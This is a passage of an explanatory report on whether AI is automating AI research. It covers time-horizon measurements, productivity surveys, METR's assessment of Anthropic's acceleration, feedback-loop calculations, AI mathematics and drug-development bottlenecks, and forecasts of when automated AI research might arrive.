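AI agents do best when a problem has a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but have low success rates on complex debugging. Chan and colleagues mention that AI systems working alone found better solutions than human experts to a research problem in AI safety. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, describes a test in which models had to reproduce research results. Their success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum score fifteen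 months later. Such a test leaves out much of what makes research difficult, because somebody has already chosen the question and found the answer.

### How far time horizons can be trusted

The main version of METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Chan and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

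METR found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports METR's warning that measurements near that level are noisy. A model that could reliably finish a week's work might score about the same as one that could barely finish two days' work, so the test can't show whether the doubling time has become even shorter.

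A 50% success rate is also too low for most unsupervised work. If a project consists of four 16-hour tasks and the model has an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each, it completes the whole project about 6% of the time. The model can retry failed tasks if someone checks each one, which is another reason agents need people.

The tasks in such tests have to be easy to score, unlike much real work. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found many code changes passed a benchmark's tests but would not have been good enough for the project to accept. A longer time horizon may therefore overstate how much work a laboratory can hand over to AI.

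Even so, the change has been fast. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Those who brought up time horizons said existing systems could do software tasks of one to two hours, and expected later ones to carry out research projects of 40 hours or more. Most of the 25 expected AI to speed up programming first, then do parts of the research by itself, and finally run whole research cycles. Anthropic's index would put most of the company's work in the middle of that sequence a year later.

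### What researchers report about their own speed

Another way to measure automation is to ask researchers how much faster they work. Cunningham and colleagues compare two results from the first half of 2026. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, while Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. In informal Slack polls in October, some Anthropic employees put the gain from the latest model as high as twelvefold.

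People find it very hard to judge how much of AI research is automated. They can easily see how quickly an agent wrote some code, but not how long they would have taken to write it themselves, or whether they would have written it at all. An influential study found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced open-source developers slower.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answer options.

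Even an accurate answer would not show how much faster AI itself improves, because researchers also depend on experiments and computing power. Anthropic estimated that the gain its staff reported would have to be about ten times larger for overall progress to double. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research interprets this as about a 40-fold speed-up of research labour, but guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

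That disagreement greatly affects the estimated rate of progress, if overall progress rises with a fixed power of the speed of labour. If doubling the rate of progress takes a 40-fold speed-up in labour, a fourfold speed-up makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. If doubling takes a fivefold speed-up, the same fourfold speed-up makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research also doubts that the fourfold gain was real.

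### Whether models are improving faster

The most direct test is whether new models improve on old ones faster than before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. But AI did little AI research in 2024, and Epoch AI links the change to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to greater use of reinforcement learning. Progress can become nearly twice as fast without much automation, so a faster trend in 2026 isn't proof of automation.

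Anthropic calculates a similar index for its own models, and the scores rose steadily until Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how much the apparent acceleration depends on where the new trend begins. If it begins with Claude Opus 4.5, growth increased from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it begins with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth increased from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate comes from a single jump of about eight points in two months. The post suggests that Mythos Preview may simply have been larger than its predecessors, in which case the jump could be temporary.

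Anthropic's conclusions were cautious for most of the year. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but had not yet doubled its speed. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), where he interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

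The most thorough outside evidence came in November from METR, which had worked with Anthropic from August to October with access to information about training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, by Anthropic's own index, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3. It concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain.

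This is compatible with what Anthropic said in August. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7, still short of double. Most of AI's contribution came from researchers using it as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more. So AI can speed up progress a great deal while people remain necessary. METR had already criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains.

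METR gave reasons its estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved more on these than on others. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the estimate could understate the future pace if AI takes over more of the research.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but argued that publishing the exact causes of the acceleration would show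 other companies how to go faster. Later that month, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for automated research.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Faster progress may not sustain itself. Much of the speed-up could be a one-time gain from new tools, after which progress would need more chips and staff to go any faster. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether the feedback was already strong enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or staff.

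The calculation multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the result is above 1:

1. *r*, the returns to research effort. They take this to be 1.
2. The effect of better models on research effort, which is the unknown.
3. The effect of algorithmic efficiency on the capability of models. They estimate this at 6.5, with capability measured as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

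The unknown therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%, because a one-point gain takes about a 15% improvement in efficiency and, when *r* is 1, progress speeds up only if research effort grows at least as fast as efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

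Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. The two models are 16 points apart. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, it rose by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To meet the condition, it would have had to rise more than ninefold.

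The fourfold gain is probably too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would be only about 4% per point. And when research also depends on experiments, speeding up labour raises research effort by a smaller factor. If labour has a weight of one-third, as in one of the earlier estimates of *r*, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

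But 9% is an average, and the effect seems to be growing. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the total gain would still be fourfold, but the gain per point would have risen from about 6% to about 19%, the latter above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the effect has probably been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

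### The weakest inputs

The effect of better models on research effort is the weakest part of the calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. Productivity studies usually compare people who have AI with people who don't, but the calculation depends on how much one more point of capability adds.

They suggest estimating this effect from spending instead. One study implies that a one-point improvement in AI researchers is worth about as much as running 16 to 35% more copies of them. If companies spend their money where it helps most, the effect on research as a whole depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If that share is 10%, one more point adds at most about 3% to research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers, even if one point were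 worth 35% more copies. That would suggest that companies are still well below the threshold. But the study dates from 2023, and there are no public data on the share.

The value of *r* is also uncertain. It ranges from about 0.8 to 2.1 depending on the estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency, and outsiders have little reliable information on the computing power used to train models since 2024. At the top of that range, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and a fourfold gain in productivity would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though a twofold gain would not. At the bottom, the threshold would rise to almost 20%.

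The third quantity is the best measured, because many models have public scores. Estimates of it still depend on the assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which experiments by Gundlach and colleagues contradict.

### What companies could report

AI companies could supply much of the missing information, but nobody requires them to report it in a standard form. Chan and colleagues say that existing rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what to measure. Voluntary reports are incomplete and vary between companies. The problem could get worse if companies stop releasing their best research models. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on this, half expected companies to keep such models for their own use.

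Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to them and to independent auditors. Some of these indicators would help in judging whether an intelligence explosion is likely. The most useful is how a company divides its research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. This would improve estimates of *r* and provide the data missing from the calculation based on spending. Companies would also report how much limited computing power and data, long training runs, and tasks that are hard to automate slow them down.

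Other indicators of whether an explosion had begun would include the fraction of research contributions that AI makes and the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. Both need tracking, because AI's share of contributions could rise to 90% while the rate of efficiency improvement barely changed. Cunningham and colleagues propose adding randomised trials that give some researchers a better model than others, which would directly measure how much extra capability helps researchers.

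The remaining indicators concern human control: how a company decides to use a new model more widely in its own research, which important research decisions involve AI, how people oversee it, and what has gone wrong. Anthropic already publishes some data of this kind. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. Chan and colleagues would apply the strongest reporting and auditing requirements to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or pass a set level of ability at it.

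## From faster AI research to inventions in other fields

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. That is reasonable given his definition, because a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity would also be better at inventing drugs and engines. But an intelligence explosion could start with much narrower machines, which might improve AI very quickly while still being mediocre at chemistry. Also, even a perfectly designed drug is no use until someone has made it, tested it and persuaded doctors to prescribe it.

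### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish broad capabilities, which raise economic output, from narrow ones, which help improve algorithms. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI could therefore get better at its own research at an accelerating rate while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how strongly gains in algorithmic efficiency improve them, and on whether that effect weakens as efficiency rises. Suppose the feedback loops in AI research have a total strength of 1.2, above the threshold of 1, and each 1% rise in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3%. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 0.9. Because this is below 1, growth in broad capabilities slows even though AI research is speeding up. If the effect weakened by only 0.1%, the result would be 1.1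 and both would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues find this weakening plausible. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while practical work may depend on data that developers don't have.

They expect AI to advance first where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, because a model can learn from its own attempts. As TechSpot points out, this is harder in creative work or ethics, where it is less clear what counts as correct. A company testing a drug against a disease that progresses over a year has to wait a year for one answer. Within AI research, too, it takes few resources to check whether a finished model now runs more cheaply, but many to find out whether a new basic design is better.

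Progress could be very uneven, with solutions to old problems in mathematics and new materials from computational chemistry, but little change in messier fields. The gap might not last, because Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing its test scores could discover how to learn from very few examples or how to keep learning while in use, and either would help in almost every field.

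### Mathematics, the easiest case

Mathematics is one of the fields best suited to AI. A proof needs no laboratory, factory or licence, and a computer can check it once someone has written it in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model did most of the work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average published result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service.

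The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, and the share was about the same in late November, when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reviewed the reactions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

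The 722 manuscripts don't show how often the model succeeds, because OpenAI chose what to publish. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands.

Epoch AI built a test that avoids this kind of selection. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that are still open, and some of the first open problems that AI solved were his. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a set of 68 Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of them, chose the 68 from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each AI gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove the statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, one of five AIs in the first round, solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

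By late October, about two months after the launch, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI (2026). That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and on any budget, so it doesn't measure any one model's ability. Still, a quarter is a lot to solve in that time, since the problems were chosen for their difficulty.

A Lean proof can't show that a result is new or important. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing solutions in papers that Bloom didn't know about.

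A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for smooth fluid flow can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

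In late October, OpenAI claimed three more results. One would overturn the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles. Another would show that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* and Inc. Russia describe who is checking the results.

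| Claim | Computer checking | What people still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results | Errors in the rest, and how new and important the results are |
| Navier–Stokes | Lean proof | Why the proof and the paper differ, and who deserves the credit |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Lean proof published | Whether it holds up, which three specialists are examining |
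| Yang–Mills theory exists | Nothing public | Whether a 1,147-page proof, now with five physicists, is correct |

The dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes began when two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

Reading the results may take far longer than producing them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have "gone straight into the bin". People can't easily build on a proof they don't understand. An AI system might not have this difficulty, because it can use any theorem Lean has accepted. AI systems could therefore keep advancing mathematics quickly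 while mathematicians fell further behind.

### Biology and software

Biology requires physical experiments, which makes AI's contribution harder to separate from people's. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. But a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

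Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic claimed only that Claude helped. If Claude relied on the group's findings, its contribution came after years of laboratory work. The case would then show that AI can help people interpret evidence, but not that it can speed up invention by avoiding the years spent collecting that evidence.

Even in software, which needs no laboratory, faster programming has led to only a modest rise in finished products. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

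Taken at face value, these numbers mean 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took about twice as much coding as before. Amdahl's law gives a similar result if coding is about a third of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build and finding out whether anyone wants it. Some of the extra coding may have improved the products, but the downloads are little evidence that users noticed.

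### From a molecule to a medicine

The drug rentosertib shows how much work can remain after AI helps design something. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule that blocks the protein. The company says it went from choosing the target to having a candidate drug in about 18 months, finishing in early 2021.

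In November 2024, more than three years later, Insilico announced the first results on whether the drug might help patients. *Nature Medicine* published the peer-reviewed version in June 2025. In the trial, 71 people took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. This was encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people, and regulators normally want larger and longer trials before they approve a drug.

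Computation can help at every step, but by very different amounts.

| Step | What computation can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choosing a target and a molecule | Making the molecule |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Choosing experiments and analysing results | Waiting for cells and animals to respond |
| Trials in people | Choosing doses and suitable patients | Recruiting patients and waiting for effects |
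| Approval | Preparing and reading documents | Decisions for which officials are accountable |
| Manufacture | Planning the process | Building plants and testing how long the drug keeps |
| Adoption | Identifying patients who would benefit | Persuading doctors, patients and insurers |

Drug trials are especially hard to shorten. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a company has to give it to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Better reasoning doesn't reduce that number. An AI that could predict the harm from the molecule's structure would avoid the problem, but it would probably have to learn from a lot of data on how earlier drugs affected people.

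Suppose a drug takes 12 years to get from the first idea to patients, and two of those years are spent on design. If AI makes design instantaneous, the drug still takes ten years. But a long delay doesn't by itself limit how many drugs arrive. If AI designs 100 good drugs where chemists would have designed ten, and hospitals can test them all, patients will wait ten years and then get ten times as many new medicines. In practice, trials compete for patients, doctors and money, which also limits how many can be run.

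AI could also make better use of each trial. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better design raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines, even if each trial took just as long.

### The dispute over the last invention

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, challenged Good's claim in a March 2026 essay in Arab News, *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?* Frey compares invention to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle *Challenger* had excellent engines and software, but it broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Similarly, a medical breakthrough doesn't improve anyone's life if it can't get through trials, manufacturing and approval. As AI takes over the early steps,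 people move to the remaining ones.

Frey adds that machines would have to outperform people who use those machines, as well as people working alone. He cites the board game Go, in which programs had seemed unbeatable for years until 2023, when an amateur reliably beat a leading one by steering it into unusual positions. The example supports Frey's case for partnership, but it is weaker evidence that people have an insight machines lack, because another program had found the amateur's strategy.

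Frey's remaining argument concerns know-how that nobody has written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to see Henry Ford's factories because no blueprint contained the routines that made the factories work. Recording everything workers do might capture some of this know-how, but he expects workers to hold back what they know and privacy law to limit the recording.

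Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades too. A recent survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues fits this view. Nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of only 1.4% over the next three.

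These are good reasons to expect delays, but earlier technologies are an uncertain guide to how quickly AI will be adopted, because AI can help with its own adoption. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to use electricity, whereas an AI system could help them redesign the factory.

The main reply to the sceptics is that the slow steps are slow partly because of how people carry them out. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) concedes that some experiments can't go faster, but suggests that nobody can tell in advance which ones. For example, growing a silicon crystal takes time, but a clever researcher might learn the same thing from a much smaller and quicker experiment.

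Simulation has already shortened some work of this kind. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shape of many proteins in minutes, while measuring one could take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades. In fields with few such measurements, someone will have to make more before a similar system can be trained.

Robots could collect that data day and night. They might also partly weaken Frey's argument about know-how, because once one robot had learned a practical skill, developers could copy that skill to identical robots. But factories have to build each robot, so robots can't multiply as quickly as software copies.

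Institutions can also move much faster than usual. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Governments paid for much of the work and accepted financial risks that companies normally avoid, and manufacturing began before the trials were over. The vaccine arrived years sooner than most, but almost all of the eleven months between sequence and authorisation came after the design was settled.

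Chan and colleagues say that even machines that surpass people at everything might not greatly accelerate technology, because it takes time to run experiments, build supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation. These delays affect some technologies more than others. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture each vaccine dose and give it to a patient.

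Part of the dispute is over what "invention" means. If it means finding a design that works, machines could plausibly take over invention in mathematics and software first, and later in fields where simulation is reliable. If it means delivering something people can use, as Frey intends, then matching human inventors is not enough, because machines or people would also have to do the physical and institutional work.

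### Chips, factories and money

The delays between design and use also affect AI itself, because better chips are physical inventions. Forethought describes three types of intelligence explosion: in the first, AI improves only software; in the second, it also improves chip technology; and in the third, it improves chip production as well. Each addition brings a slower feedback loop. A better chip design has to be manufactured, even if an existing factory can make it, and expanding production may require new factories and machines.

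The slower loops can still matter a great deal. Software can improve only so much on a fixed set of chips. More or better chips raise that limit and ease the shortage of compute for experiments, so an explosion that began in software and stalled could resume years later, once the new hardware arrived.

Software and hardware can also keep each other accelerating when neither could do so alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, gives the general condition for a network of technologies in which progress in one can speed up research in the others. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the condition uses a table of elasticities, which measure how much a 1% improvement in each technology speeds up the improvement of every other. Progress accelerates by itself if the table's dominant eigenvalue,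 which measures the strength of feedback across the whole network, is above 1.

Here is an invented example with two technologies.

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software improvement | +0.7% | +0.5% |
| Pace of chip improvement | +0.3% | +0.6% |

Software alone has a strength of 0.7 and chips alone 0.6, so either would slow down without the other. Together they have a dominant eigenvalue of about 1.04, so progress accelerates. For two technologies that are both below 1, a simpler test for acceleration is whether the product of the cross-effects (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15) is larger than the product of the shortfalls from 1 (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). If better chips sped up software by only 0.35% instead of 0.5%, the product of the cross-effects would fall to about 0.11 and progress would slow down.

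This shows how automating research in both software and hardware could produce an explosion that automating either alone would not. But the test gives only the direction of the trend. An eigenvalue of 1.04 is so close to 1 that the acceleration would be very gradual, and waiting for factories would delay it further.

Money creates another loop. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data to make still better models. This can happen within one company, long before AI has much effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of these financial loops to that of the loop within AI research, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. By their rough calculation, one more point of capability has recently raised research effort by about 9%, compared with the 15% needed for the research loop to sustain itself. That gives the research loop a strength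 of about 0.6, so the financial loops would have to add more than about 0.4 for progress to accelerate.

They leave estimating those loops to future work, but their formula shows roughly how strong the loops would have to be. If computing makes up two-thirds of research spending, and we ignore data, each extra point of capability would have to raise a company's budget by about 4%. At 15 points a year, better models alone would have to increase the budget by about 80% a year. This may be possible, since AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year. But nobody knows how much of that growth came from better models and how much from new customers for existing ones. Investors also provide much of the companies' budgets, in the hope of future revenue.

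The calculation assumes that companies can turn more money into more chips and data centres without driving up prices. As they buy a larger share of what the world can produce, they become more likely to drive prices up. They may also be unable to build some data centres they can afford. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

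## When forecasters expect the threshold to be crossed

Good and Vinge both predicted when machines more intelligent than people would arrive. Good's dates have passed, and Vinge's is about four years away. Current forecasts range from 2027 to 2050 and beyond, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

### The early dates

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that machines would be designing better machines by 1978. He admitted that he might be wrong, and that machines might only get very good at finding information, translate languages quickly, and write music and poetry that seemed uninspired. He thought they would probably go further. If they didn't, he expected any explosive progress in science to come mainly from specially bred human geniuses.

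In his 1965 paper, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but a forecaster who says "more probable than not" may expect to be wrong almost half the time, so this miss alone is weak evidence of bad judgement.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In late 2026 no machine surpasses people at intellectual work in general, so his forecast could still come true. In his abstract, he predicted more boldly that the world would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023.

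Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop he describes, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, though a minority thought computers might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge could not work out from even a correct hardware forecast when people would know how to write the software, which he expected to take many false starts. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing within thirty years for the past thirty years, and Vinge named specific years to avoid the same criticism.

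These misses are a reason to distrust confident dates. But Good and Vinge had no machines that did any substantial part of AI research, while today's forecasters can measure how quickly such machines are improving.

### What the current dates refer to

Several early forecasts fall around 2028. OpenAI gives a target date in *Research acceleration*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his probabilities in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from recent trends. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its dates for automated coding in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025).

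The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a much later date, from a survey in April and May 2026. The survey concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
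| Jack Clark | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, if recent trends continue |
| AI Futures Project | AI surpasses human engineers at coding | Medians of 2027 and 2028 in April 2025, since moved later |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

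OpenAI's date is a goal, so the company could miss it without having misjudged the technology. Clark's event is the closest to full automation of AI research. Chan and colleagues' event is easier to reach, because people could still choose the projects. Automated coding is easier still, because it leaves the rest of the research to people. On full automation, Chan and colleagues say only that people should take seriously the possibility that it happens within the next few years.

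The agreement on 2028 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasts aren't independent. Clark is one of Chan's co-authors, and so is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The AI Futures Project and Chan's team also rely on METR's time horizons, so an error in those measurements would affect both forecasts.

The median of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts thought 80% likely. On that condition, they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. For someone who held exactly these views, the unconditional median would fall between 2050 and 2065.

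Clark's forecast and the panel's could both be right only if AI became able to build its own successor two decades before it could do other office work. Such a long gap would be strange if an intelligence explosion followed the automation of AI research. It would make more sense if progress slowed after that automation, or if AI became excellent at improving algorithms while its other skills lagged.

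### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast a date is to assume a measured trend will continue. Chan and colleagues do this with METR's time horizon, whose doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about three. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026, METR's minimum estimate for Mythos Preview. Five doublings would bring it to 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

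| Doubling time | Time for five doublings | When the horizon reaches 512 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | Summer 2027 |
| 4 months | 20 months | Late 2027 |
| 7 months | 35 months | Early 2029 |

The choice between the older and the newer trend therefore moves the date by more than a year and a half. Mid-2028 leaves some room for the newer trend to slow down.

One researcher at a leading AI company made a similar calculation in an interview with Field and colleagues in August or September 2025. He assumed that the horizon would double every four months and thought it might need five more doublings to reach 40 hours, which would have taken until about spring 2027. A horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 was ahead of that schedule.

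Extrapolation can give too early a date because test tasks are easier than real work. If AI needs a horizon ten times longer than the tests suggest before it can handle real projects, the horizon has to double about 3.3 more times. That takes 10 months if it doubles every three months, and 23 months if it doubles every seven. The difference between tests and real work may therefore delay the date by only a year or two, as long as the trend continues. A delay of decades would require the trend to break, or research to depend on something that a longer horizon doesn't bring, such as knowing which question to ask.

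### Building a model

Other forecasters model the steps that lead to automation. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project used two methods. The first extended the time-horizon trend. The second estimated when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and how long it would then take to progress to real work at the leading company.

Using the first method, the forecaster Eli Lifland got a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. Using the second, he got 2028, with an interval from 2025 to beyond 2050. In May 2025, an updated version of the first method gave him a median of 2029, with an interval from 2026 to 2052. The two-year shift in his median, over about a month, is small compared with the 26-year width of that interval.

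A bigger change came in December 2025, when *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the group's median for full coding automation three to five years later than it had been in April. Adding that shift to the earlier medians gives a date between 2030 and 2033. The shift came mostly from a better model of how AI speeds up AI research, and less from new evidence about AI's abilities, so further revisions to the model could change the forecast again.

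Simpler models make fewer assumptions that could be wrong, but they leave more out. Longterm Wiki summarises a deliberately simple model from METR that measures progress by task automation and projects that AI will do about 99% of AI research by around 2032.

A model may also identify a threshold without dating it. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, put the gain in research productivity at about 9% per point of capability, below the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Nobody has measured how fast this gain is growing. It would reach 15% in about nine months if it doubled every year, but would take more than five years if it grew by a tenth every year.

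### Asking panels of forecasters

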